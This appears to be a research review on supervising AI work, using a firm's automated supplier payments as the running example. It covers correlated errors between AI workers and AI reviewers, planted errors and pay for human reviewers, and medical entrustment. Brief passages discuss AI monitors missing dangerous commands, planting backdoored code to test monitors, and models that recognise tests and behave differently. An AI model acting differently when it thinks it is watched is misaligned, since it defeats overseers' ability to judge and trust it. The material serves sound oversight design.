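Even recent models miss harder errors. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 code changes, all of which had passed the usual tests but 55 of which were wrong. The largest model, Opus 5.5, accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no other setting did better. These figures may overstate the models' failures, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the test that exposed the fault may check for more than the original request required.

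The information an AI reviewer is given can matter more than the choice of model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that had read three passages on building costs and replied that they didn't give the cost of adding a second floor. An AI reviewer given only the reply approved it in all three runs. When it was also given the passages, it found the price range in the first passage.

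On a larger set of claims, AI reviewers that couldn't see the source scored at most 0.587 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while those that could see it scored at least 0.775. Paying 10 to 17 times as much for a better model didn't close the gap. For the example firm, an AI reviewer that sees the draft payment but not the invoice and contract would be nearly worthless.

### Errors that the checker and the worker share

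An AI reviewer can have all the documents and still make the same mistake as the system it checks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two systems are wrong about the same thing:

share both get wrong = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Two systems with error rates of 10% and 5% are both wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and 5% of the time if the worse system is wrong whenever the better one is.

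Correlation matters even more when errors are rare. Suppose the example firm's AI system and its AI reviewer each misjudge 0.5% of payments. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same payment about once every four months. With one of their methods, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Of the 50 payments the firm's system misjudges each month, the reviewer would also misjudge about 18 if the two models came from the same family, or 13 if they came from different families. These correlations come from models that judged simple true-or-false claims and made far more mistakes than the firm's system, so they may not hold for payments. But even a modest correlation would let through many times more errors than if the two systems' errors were independent.

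Using a model from another developer may reduce shared errors, but the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models, so the problem could grow as models improve. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, switching families hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim. The rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with one method, and 8.4% and 8.9% with another.

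*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports better results with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't clearly better than two reviews by the other developer's model, which may have been the stronger reviewer.

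Adding more AI reviewers has limits too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models from seven families carried only about as much information as two independent votes. Litvak did raise the number of errors caught from 71 to 93 by pooling systems, but counted an error as caught if any system mentioned it, whereas the panel decided by majority. A firm that wants to miss as little as possible should investigate an item if any AI reviewer objects, and accept the extra false alarms.

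It also matters whether the AI reviewer can change the work or only flag problems. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), a GPT-5.5 coding agent reviewed and revised programs written by the stronger Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 fixed three failing programs and broke 13 that had worked. With the roles reversed, Claude fixed 26 and broke five.

People are usually the last check for errors that both systems share, but they may not catch them reliably. When Anthropic's automated check in Claude Code let a dangerous command through, testers rarely stopped it either. Checks that work differently are more likely to be independent. For example, a badly scanned invoice can't affect a bank's transfer limit, because the limit doesn't depend on invoice data.

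### Fixed and risk-based checks in other professions

International auditing standards require financial auditors to assess where a company's accounts are most likely to be materially wrong and to do more work there. Auditors must also test every material class of transactions, however low they judge its risk, and make part of their selection unpredictable. These two requirements serve the same purpose as a random sample of the lowest-risk tier. The support for all these rules is mostly professional experience and reasoning. Mock and Wright (1999) examined plans from real audits and found that the plans varied little with the clients' risks, so adopting a risk-based rule may not change what people do.

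Clinical trials provide stronger evidence. Sponsors used to send monitors to every hospital to compare the trial data with patients' records, often line by line. In a German study called ADAMON, Brosteanu and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 trials to either extensive visits or monitoring adapted to each trial's risks. The first group received more than twice as many visits. Independent auditors later found major problems in the records of 996 of 1,618 patients, with no marked difference between the two groups. This shows that the sponsors could safely cut their visits, but not that the risk-based visits caught much, since most patients had a major problem anyway.

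Federal rules require laboratories in the United States to re-examine at least 10% of the cervical smears that a first reader has called negative, before they report the results. The selection must include random cases as well as patients at higher than average risk of cervical cancer. A random 10% can catch at most 10% of the abnormalities that the first readers missed, and only 6% if the second readers catch 60% of the abnormalities they re-examine. The rule therefore does more to monitor the readers than to protect individual patients.

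British laboratories chose to quickly recheck every negative smear. Arbyn and Schenck (2000) combined studies of this method and concluded that it finds more missed abnormalities than fully rereading 10% of the negative smears. Trained readers can apparently spot some abnormal smears at a glance, but a quick look may not reveal a wrong figure in a contract.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

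Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, override it and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

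The article sets no sampling rate, catch rate or minimum time per item, so a bank that scores loan applicants with AI still has to decide how many of the decisions people should review. The article covers only uses that the Act classes as high-risk, which include hiring and credit scoring but not paying suppliers.

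## Planted errors and pay: keeping reviewers attentive

Once the example firm has chosen which payments to check, it still needs its reviewers to check them carefully, even though nearly all of them are right. It could pay reviewers by results, but the obvious way to do this becomes more expensive as the AI system improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

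### Why paying for correct work gets expensive

Suppose a reviewer earns a fixed sum, w, for every item that is correct when they pass it on. When the AI system is right, they earn w without checking, so checking raises their pay only on the few items that are wrong.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, put this into a model. The AI system is wrong with probability p. In the simplest version, a reviewer who makes effort e, between 0 and 1, catches an error with probability e, and the effort costs them e²/2. The reviewer's expected gain per item is

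w × (1 − p × (1 − e)) − e²/2

A little more effort raises expected pay at the rate w × p and raises the cost at the rate e. The reviewer stops where the two are equal, so to get effort e the firm has to pay

w = e / p

With a catch rate of 80% and an AI error rate of 1%, the pay is 80 units per correct item, while the reviewer's effort costs only 0.32 units. Nearly all the money goes to reviewers for items the AI system got right.

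In the payments example, the catch rate is 60% and the error rate is 0.5%, so the firm would have to pay 120 units. If the effort of one check is worth $20 to the reviewer, 120 units come to about $13,300 for each correct payment, while the check prevents an average loss of $66.

More elaborate schemes don't remove the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on which finished items are correct, and never falls when more of them are, the expected payment needed to sustain any given effort grows without limit as p approaches zero. The result covers bonuses for a perfect month, random spot checks and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. For reviewers who value every dollar equally, the minimum payment grows at least in proportion to ln(1/p), which grows much more slowly than 1/p. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, a simple payment per correct item has to rise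 tenfold, but this minimum rises by only half. A clever scheme might therefore be much cheaper than the simple one.

The theorem doesn't apply to a firm that keeps the AI system's drafts, because it assumes that the firm sees only whether the finished item is right. Such a firm can see which errors a reviewer corrected and pay for those alone. A reward of 80 units per real error found gives the same incentive as 80 units per correct item, but costs an average of only 0.64 units per item because the firm pays it on 0.8% of items. However, the rewards become larger and rarer as the AI system improves. At an error rate of 0.01%, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors would find one in 12,500 items, or about one every two years at 20 minutes an item, and few people would stay alert that long for a reward of any size.

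According to Wharton, a firm facing the paradox may rationally delay adopting better AI, do without human review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the firm plant errors in a share ρ of the items it sends for review and pay a bonus b for each one the reviewer corrects. (They call these items sentinels.) The reviewer's expected gain is then ρ × b × e − e²/2, and the best effort is

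e = ρ × b

The reviewer's effort no longer depends on the AI system's own error rate. If the firm plants errors in 5% of items and pays 16 units for each one caught, the reviewer chooses an effort of 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, as before. The expected bonus is 0.05 × 16 × 0.8 = 0.64 units per item.

| AI error rate | Pay per correct item for an 80% catch rate | Average planted-error bonus per item for the same catch rate |
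|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 units | 0.64 units |
| 1% | 80 units | 0.64 units |
| 0.1% | 800 units | 0.64 units |

Based on the example firm's figures, bonuses for planted errors would average about $40 per payment instead of $13,300. The firm also has to create the planted errors and have someone read them.

The scheme depends on reviewers responding to pay, knowing the rules, and being unable to recognise a planted item without checking it. The last assumption is the weakest. Suppose reviewers can recognise half of the planted items at a glance. They will collect those bonuses easily. Any other item is then half as likely to carry a bonus, so they reduce their effort on the rest to about 0.4. The firm would record a catch rate of about 70% on its planted errors while its reviewers caught about 40% of the real ones.

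A carelessly designed bonus would also reward false alarms, since a reviewer who flagged every payment would earn every bonus. Yin and colleagues avoid this by paying only when the reviewer submits the right answer. A payments reviewer should likewise have to name the fault, such as a changed bank account, to earn the bonus.

In simulations of data labelling, planting errors and choosing items better together cut the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 80% with survey answers and roughly 70% with proteins. But the simulated reviewers followed the equations exactly, so these results can't show how people would behave.

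### How people respond to incentives

Experiments suggest that people look harder when they are paid for finding errors. Kunar and colleagues describe one in which rewarding participants for correct answers and fining them for misses reduced the prevalence effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* also found a smaller prevalence effect when the rarest targets earned the highest rewards.

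*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested bonuses for people who worked with AI advice. Bonuses that varied with the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but they increased mental load, and people finished fewer tasks. Some people also relied less on the AI when it was clearly better than they were. A firm that pays reviewers to be vigilant should expect slower reviews and some needless corrections.

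Money may not always be necessary. Untrained people searching mammograms missed fewer cancers when Kunar and colleagues stressed the medical importance of the task. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people searching for letters but not those searching mammograms, perhaps because looking for cancer was already motivating. Authority may matter too. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes a model by economist Susan Athey in which people make more effort when they have authority, so a firm may do better to leave decisions to them even when the AI would decide better.

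### Experiments with planted targets

Planted errors could also help without any bonus, because they make errors less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, in four experiments with students searching for letters on a screen. In the first, 102 students searched 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T, and got no feedback. In another block, the researchers added 50 extra displays. For half of the students, these were scattered through the block and all contained a T. For the rest, they came together in the middle, and half contained a T. After each extra display, the program showed whether it had contained a T and where. Both arrangements raised the share of Ts that students found in the regular displays, and false alarms stayed at about 2% or less.

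In two later experiments, students searched for either a T or an O. Adding scattered extra targets raised the hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in the other. Misses fell by about a fifth, again with no clear change in false alarms. The extra displays helped even without feedback, though students who got feedback did better overall.

But the benefit was narrow. When every planted target was a T, students got no better at finding an O, and vice versa. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers had planted most, but didn't look at more of the display, which may explain this. If the example firm plants only wrong amounts, its reviewers may get better at spotting those but no better at spotting a changed bank account. The firm should plant several kinds of error, especially those it most fears.

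An older method puts the frequent targets in short bursts. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues with simulated luggage. Only 2% of bags held a target, but participants occasionally got a block of 40 bags in which half did, with feedback. Their miss rate was then no higher for rare targets than for frequent ones, but they raised more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues explain that people who get feedback only during the bursts judge from them how common targets are, and keep expecting targets afterwards. The effect fades within a few dozen images. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports a similar test with newly trained airport screeners, whose improvement carried over to the next set of bags, where threats were rare again.

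The most direct comparison with double review gave a disappointing result. Breast-screening services in the Australian state of Victoria have two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third settles any disagreement. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested having one person read each image and use the time saved to read extra images, all containing a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The researchers told participants about the extra images, because a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists.

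In the first experiment, people looked for a faint T on a noisy background, and the planted targets probably raised both hits and false alarms. In the second, the targets were blurred discs meant to resemble tumours. Hits probably rose again, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and people were no better at telling targets from background. The researchers advised against a clinical trial. Each experiment had only seven pairs of untrained observers, so the size of any gain in hits is uncertain.

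Becker and colleagues' students probably made so few false alarms because the decision was easy once they looked straight at a letter. Where a faulty item closely resembles a sound one, planted errors may mostly make people more willing to call an item faulty, which can still be worthwhile. If the example firm checked every payment and false alarms rose from 7% to 20%, its reviewers would have to recheck about 1,300 more payments, which would cost $26,000 at $20 each. But a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70% would save about $110,000. A screening service has to weigh false alarms more heavily, since each one means further tests for a healthy woman.

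### Projected threats at airports

Airports routinely plant errors. Their X-ray systems project stored pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto images of real luggage, and notify screeners immediately when they spot one. Under EU rules, many airports require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to judge 600 images with projected threats from one European airport. The screeners considered 34% of them unrealistic. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and only 8% for threats inside bags. Some bombs appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe, and some guns lay in plain view where no attacker would put them.

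Screeners at the airport caught 88% of projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the figure for real threats is probably lower, because the unrealistic images are easier to spot. The projected images are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on them tend to do well on a separate certification test.

Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners found the work more engaging. That comparison doesn't show how much the projected images themselves helped. Detailed performance data are secret, and neither article reports how the system affects false alarms.

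### Measuring the catch rate

Planted errors would let the firm estimate its reviewers' catch rate from the share they catch, even if planting them did nothing for attention. If reviewers catch 18 out of 30, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 77%. If 500 checks then turn up no errors, the upper bound on the error rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 1.5%, depending on where in that interval the true catch rate lies.

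If the firm plants errors in 5% of its 500 monthly checks, it gets 25 results a month, enough to roughly estimate the whole team's catch rate within about five weeks. Judging individual reviewers takes much longer. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 60% who sees eight planted errors will catch three or fewer about 17% of the time, so an employer that disciplined people on such small numbers would often punish them for bad luck.

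A firm that plants errors only in the review queue measures its reviewers' catch rate. To measure the whole system, including the chance that nobody looks, it has to scatter errors through all the work. Pistillo and colleagues propose that leading AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, across everything their agents do and report the share that neither AI monitors nor people identify. In the payments example, reviewers would catch only 3% of errors scattered this way, so a firm that reported only the 60% catch rate for its review queue would give a misleading impression of its safety.

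The same test works on AI reviewers, and it costs less because they don't get bored. *To Err Is Human* (2025) put six mistakes into each of 15 copies of research papers and ran an AI checker on every copy three times. Planted errors can't measure false alarms, so the researchers separately had people verify the problems the checker reported in 60 published papers. A firm also has to have people verify its reviewers' objections to measure false alarms.

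### Making planted errors realistic and harmless

A catch rate measured on planted errors applies to real ones only if the two are about equally hard to find. Litvak, who planted 100 errors in psychology papers, notes that nobody knows how they compare with the errors such papers naturally contain. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI system's own past mistakes, which reviewers can hardly recognise without checking the work. But the mistakes reviewers caught were probably easier to find than those they missed, so the measured catch rate may be too high. The firm should add errors that came to light later, for example through a supplier's complaint. Its reviewers find only about 1.5 errors a month, so collecting 30 would take 20 months. At first, the firm will also have to plant errors in correct payments.

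Planted errors must also never reach a supplier's account. At a 60% catch rate, reviewers would miss ten of the 25 planted payments each month. If those payments were live and cost $2,000 each, the firm would lose $20,000, and one planted copy of the severe error could cost it $1 million. Airports avoid this risk because the projected gun exists only on the screen. Anthropic similarly changed only the displayed text of a command. The example firm can put a planted payment in the review queue without creating a bank instruction, so no money moves if the reviewer approves it.

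Reviewers may resent being tested in secret, but the firm needs to hide only which items contain planted errors. Yin and colleagues' scheme works only if reviewers know how often the firm plants errors and what it pays for finding them. The firm should also show reviewers each planted error they miss. Becker and colleagues recommend this because people who never notice a planted target can't learn from it. Kunar and colleagues found that telling reviewers they miss more than they really do can also reduce misses, but reviewers who discovered the lie would have good reason to distrust the next figure.

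Planted errors leave reviewers less time for real payments. If 25 of the firm's 500 checks go to planted errors, reviewers see 475 real payments, and their catch rate has to rise from 60% to just over 63% to catch as many real errors as before. In Becker and colleagues' later experiments, planted displays made up a quarter of the total. At that share, a reviewer with a fixed number of checks whose hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6% would still find about 17% fewer real errors. Heavy planting is therefore a poor way to improve a 5% random check, though light planting is still worthwhile for measurement.

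Planting errors makes much more sense for the 500 irreversible payments that could include the severe error, because the firm already checks all of them. Adding 25 planted errors costs $500 a month in reviewer time. If they raised the catch rate by 6 percentage points, they would save an average of $60,000. Nobody has tested whether such a small share of planted errors has that effect on people who review documents.

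### A second independent reviewer

The firm could instead have two people check each payment without seeing each other's conclusions. If each catches 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. But reviewers tend to miss the same things. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, both would miss the same 28% of errors, and together they would catch 72%.

Researchers disagree about how much double review helps with rare errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports Wolfe and colleagues' finding that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. Kunar and colleagues cite experiments in which double review reduced the prevalence effect, and Becker and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive. The best second reviewer is therefore someone who catches what the first misses, even if their overall catch rate is lower. In Litvak's test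 of AI reviewers, the commercial tool Refine.ink found the most errors that no other system caught, though it was expensive per error found.

A first check catches 60% of errors, and a second reviewer adds at most 24 percentage points, so a firm with unchecked payments of equal risk should check those first. Checking all 500 irreversible payments a second time costs $10,000 a month and would save about $240,000 on average if the two reviewers' misses were unrelated, or $120,000 if their correlation were 0.5. On these figures, the firm should add the second check. It should also plant errors to measure how often both reviewers miss the same one.

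Paying reviewers for correct final output works even less well when two people review each item, because one reviewer's effort changes the result only when the other misses the error. In Yin and colleagues' model, with an AI error rate of 1% and two reviewers who each catch 80% of errors, the firm would have to pay each of them 400 units per correct item, compared with 80 for a single reviewer. A bonus for planted errors depends only on what each reviewer finds, so it still costs 0.64 units per item for each reviewer.

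## Comparing AI with junior staff: which supervision habits transfer

Companies supervised junior clerks long before they supervised AI systems, so they tend to reuse the same habits. Suppose a senior clerk at the example firm reviews a new colleague's payment and finds it would have gone to the wrong bank account. The review stops the payment, and the junior learns to compare account numbers. The senior learns that the junior can't yet handle new suppliers alone, and the junior has a reason to take care next time because someone may check again.

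If an AI system had drafted the payment, stopping it would save just as much. The other three benefits are less certain because they depend on the junior remembering the correction, having abilities that carry over from one task to another, and caring about the consequences of a mistake.

### Graduated autonomy in medicine

Medicine has an unusually explicit way of deciding how far to trust a junior. Since 2005, many training programmes have divided a doctor's work into "entrustable professional activities" (EPAs), tasks that a supervisor can hand over with more or less supervision. In *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace*, Kleijer, Pool and colleagues (2026) compare the formal decision to entrust an activity to a licence to practise that covers only that activity. A team makes this decision using direct observation, monitoring over time, conversations with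 the trainee and the results of the trainee's work. Supervisors also decide informally every day whether they can leave a trainee alone, and they can reverse that decision the next morning.

The most common supervision scale has five levels, according to *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training*. A trainee first only observes, then works under direct supervision, then with a supervisor quickly available, then with supervision from a distance or afterwards, and finally supervises others. A version for radiation technologists in Taiwan, in *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)*, splits supervision from a distance into three steps: the supervisor checks everything, then only the key items, then the key items only if needed.

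The right level of supervision also depends on the patient. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a student taking a medical history from a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor might be content with the student's summary afterwards, but might want to be in the room for a 49-year-old man with a cough and chest pain.

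The evidence that this system improves care is thin. Fernandes, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *Entrustable professional activities in medical education*, reviewed 478 studies and found only ten randomised trials. Just 57 studies had the impact of EPAs as a main focus, and 61 reported any attempt to validate the tools supervisors used to assess trainees.

Researchers know a little more about whether supervisors' ratings predict how doctors later perform without supervision. American programmes rate trainees on a related scale called Milestones, usually from 1 to 5, where 4 means ready for unsupervised practice. Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*, linked the ratings of 327 new vascular surgeons to 4,213 operations they later performed. In programmes where the average rating was 3.5, a rating one point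 higher was associated with half the odds of a major complication. In programmes with averages of 3.75 or more, there was no clear relationship. Smith and colleagues suggest that the programmes with lower averages may have been more wary of grade inflation.

*Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (Chen, Mylod and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,349 primary care doctors into their first year of practice. Those with better communication ratings got the top overall score from 83% of their patients, compared with 80% for the others. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier study of general surgeons that found no link between ratings and complications or deaths.

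Even a record that supervisors build over years of training predicts later work only modestly, and perhaps only if the supervisors are willing to give low marks. A 97% approval rate for AI outputs has the same weakness as an inflated grade.

### Why a correction does not stay with the model

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. According to Transformer's general-audience article *Teaching AI to learn*, these stay fixed once the model is in use, so telling it in a chat that it did a good job doesn't change them. The model can follow a correction for the rest of the conversation because the correction is part of the text it reads before each reply, but the next conversation starts without that text.

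Fixed weights also protect the model. If every user's feedback changed it, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and well-meaning users might eventually make it forget its original training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* adds that a firm can delete a bad document from the files a model uses, but nobody knows how to reliably remove something bad the model has learned from its weights.

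A correction lasts only if somebody puts it where the system will use it again. The simplest place is an instruction file that the AI system reads at the start of every session. Many systems also have a memory, which saves notes and retrieves the ones that seem relevant. The firm can also write an automated test that blocks any output that breaks a rule, which works even if the model fails to follow its instructions. The developer may use customers' feedback to train a later model, but the firm can't control when that happens or whether its own correction has any effect. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such training could also reinforce careless oversight, if developers train models on the approvals of people who weren't paying attention.

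### How often corrections persist

Storing a correction is much easier than getting an AI system to follow it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected cases from real coding sessions in which a user had corrected an agent. They then gave six models 19 new tasks where the same preferences, such as cleaning up temporary files, applied but weren't mentioned in the request. The agents followed 31.6% of the preferences with no record of past corrections, 42.5% with a widely used memory system, and 55.0% when given a full list of rules. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. The best result, 70.1%, came when the rules stated when they applied and the agent's work was checked against them.

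In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) report a higher figure for a similar approach. They corrected an agent's work on one company and tested whether it applied the correction to another. Compliance was 12–15% with memory systems built to store facts and 55% with a simple search through past sessions. It reached 95% with their own system, which turns corrections into short commands and shows each one at the step where it matters. They designed both the system and the 71 test scenarios, and the agent's tools were simulated, so compliance would probably be lower in daily use.

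Agents can also fail to use feedback on their current task. *Seq@K* (2026) examined 842 revisions that AI models made after receiving feedback. Of these, 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% addressed some of it, and 22% were unhelpful.

Learning broader lessons from experience is harder still. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested 17 combinations of models and agent software on 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. Feedback on a failed attempt and one chance to revise it raised the share of levels completed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best system still completed only 47.7%. In Asawa, Glaze and colleagues' *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), agents often kept mistaken early beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. Giving agents their whole history worked better than special memory systems, but the best agent achieved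 only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

These results may soon be out of date. Asawa and colleagues tested models from early 2026. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that, after feedback from ordinary use, an agent with fixed weights and an external memory solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that such memories will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Another essay there, *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, argues that models that learn by updating their weights may be closer than most people assume. But *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (October 2026) still concluded that current agents can't reliably improve from experience over long deployments.

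A better memory also preserves bad corrections. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) found that when an agent accepts a user's claim, the claim affects later chats mainly through a saved note. If a reviewer at the example firm wrongly objects to a sound payment and the AI system saves the objection as a rule, it may get every similar payment wrong from then on, so somebody has to review the notes as well as the payments.

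### What a lasting correction is worth

Suppose the example firm's AI system misreads one supplier's invoice template, which causes five of the 49 ordinary errors each month. A reviewer finds one of the five and corrects it, which saves $2,000. If nobody does anything else, the system will make 30 more of these errors over the next six months, costing $60,000.

The table applies Zhou and colleagues' results to those 30 errors. It assumes that the firm can prevent misread invoices as easily as the researchers prevented unwanted coding habits, and that hardly any of the errors would have been caught otherwise.

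| What the AI system has from the correction | Preferences followed in the experiment | Repeated errors prevented | Saving over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% | 0% | $0 |
| Notes in a memory system | 42.5% | 16% | $10,000 |
| A full list of rules | 55.0% | 34% | $21,000 |
| Rules with a stated scope, plus checks | 70.1% | 56% | $34,000 |

An automated test that blocked every misread invoice from this supplier would save the full $60,000, so writing the correction down properly is worth many times more than making it once.

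It also changes how much checking is worthwhile. If all the firm's ordinary errors came from recurring faults like this one, and each find led to a rule worth $34,000, a find would save $36,000 instead of $2,000. The break-even error rate for ordinary errors would fall from 1.7% to just under 0.1%, so checks would pay for themselves even without the severe error. But only the first find for each fault would save this much, because later ones lead to no new rule. Random checks also take time to find a fault. With 5% coverage and a 60% catch rate, reviewers would catch one of this supplier's errors about once every seven months.

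A junior clerk might have learned the lesson from a single conversation and applied it to similar templates from other suppliers. With an AI system, the firm has to pay somebody to write a rule, decide how widely it applies and confirm that it works. If a manager spends an hour explaining a mistake to a chatbot, the explanation won't affect its work the next day unless the system saves it.

### Whether checks make the worker more careful

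A junior who knows that a manager checks one payment in twenty may take more care over all twenty. Random checks don't have this effect on an AI system, because a check after the work is done can't change the weights of the model that did it. Telling the system that an auditor will read its work might improve the result, but the firm could tell it that without checking anything.

Some models can recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do. Good results on an obvious test may therefore be weak evidence of how they handle ordinary work. The firm should pick its sample from finished payments, so that nothing in a task can reveal whether a person will check it.

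Checks can still make people more careful. An employee who passes on AI work without reading it, as in Huang and colleagues' model, has more reason to read it if a manager may ask about it later. Checks also give a vendor more reason to be careful if its contract depends on the error rate.

### How people judge what an AI system can do

A trainee who can solve hard problems can almost always solve easy ones, so a manager can learn a lot from a few examples. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) tested whether people reason the same way about AI. The study used 414 school mathematics problems and measured how hard each was for people. ChatGPT 3.5, a 2023 model, solved 82% of them, and the average person solved 67%. But ChatGPT failed about as often on the problems people found easy as on those they found hard.

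Participants still expected the model to do worse on problems that are hard for people. They also lost more confidence when it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard one. These are sensible ways to judge a person, but they were misleading here because a problem's difficulty for people didn't predict the model's mistakes.

In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had people repeatedly choose between a human and an AI for easy and hard problems, and showed them whether each choice succeeded. Humans were right on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of both. For ten problems of each kind, using the AI only for the hard ones would give 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 for using only the AI and 10.1 for using only humans. After 60 rounds, 34% of participants still chose the AI for everything when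 it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the same AI was presented as a "black box". The share who made the best choice was 55% with the humanlike presentation and 73% with the black box. If a humanlike presentation encourages people to use an AI for everything, thinking of it as a junior colleague may do so too.

The same tendency can make people reject a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents mistakes by a parenting-advice chatbot whose answers were mostly very useful. The mistaken answers were all equally useless, but some misread the question in a way a person might, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy, while others were stranger. Of the parents who saw the more understandable mistakes, 49% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones.

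*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, April 2026) found a weaker effect. In the study, 577 people saw an AI tool make one, three or five mistakes in ten attempts at drawing diagrams. The mistakes were either all on simple diagrams or all on complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Their average bid was 27 cents after one mistake, 24 after three and 21 after five. Mistakes on simple diagrams lowered bids by only a cent or two more than mistakes on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

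The two studies measured different things. Anthis and colleagues used a single kind of task, and their easy and hard versions differed mainly in size, so participants had less reason to draw conclusions about the tool's general ability. On a separate questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, mistakes on simple diagrams did have a larger effect. The bids also suggest that people respond too little to the error rate itself. Going from one mistake in ten to five cut the tool's expected payout from 45 cents to 25, if its record was a good guide, but bids fell by only 6 cents. (Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected to do worse than the examples.)

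### How much a track record proves

Examiners usually assume that one underlying ability accounts for much of a person's performance in a subject, and that people roughly agree on which problems are hard. If so, success on one task is good evidence about the next. These assumptions fit AI systems less well. A clerk who did well at most finance tasks would be unlikely to fail two reconciliations out of three, but one otherwise accurate model in Ahuja's tests did. The AI's record on routine invoices therefore gives the example firm some evidence about how it will handle refunds, but much less than the same record from a person would.

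The record also becomes weaker evidence when the vendor replaces the model. A clerk who returns from a training course still has the same habits and knowledge of the suppliers. A new model may have entirely different weights, and it can be better on average while making mistakes the old one never made. Changing the instruction file or the documents the system can see may have a similar but smaller effect.

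*Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation* describes an activity that occupational therapy trainees learn to do alone. The description includes the potential risks of failure and an expiration date for the supervisor's trust. A firm could write a similar description for each task it delegates to AI, with the permission expiring whenever the model changes.

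### Where AI is easier to supervise

Copies of an AI system that share the same weights and instructions tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so finding one error is more useful. If the supplier with the misread template sends 20 invoices a month and reviewers find one error, they can check the other 19 for $380. On average, four of those are wrong, an error rate of about 21%. Reviewers now know which field to check, so they should catch nearly all four and save about $8,000, provided the payments haven't gone out or the supplier returns the money. If 20 clerks had handled the invoices, reviewers would learn much less about the other 19 clerks' work from one clerk's mistake.

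Shared mistakes also increase the number of errors on a bad day. Twenty clerks are unlikely to all misread a new form in the same way on the same morning, but 20 copies of one model may well do so, and an AI reviewer may make the same mistake.

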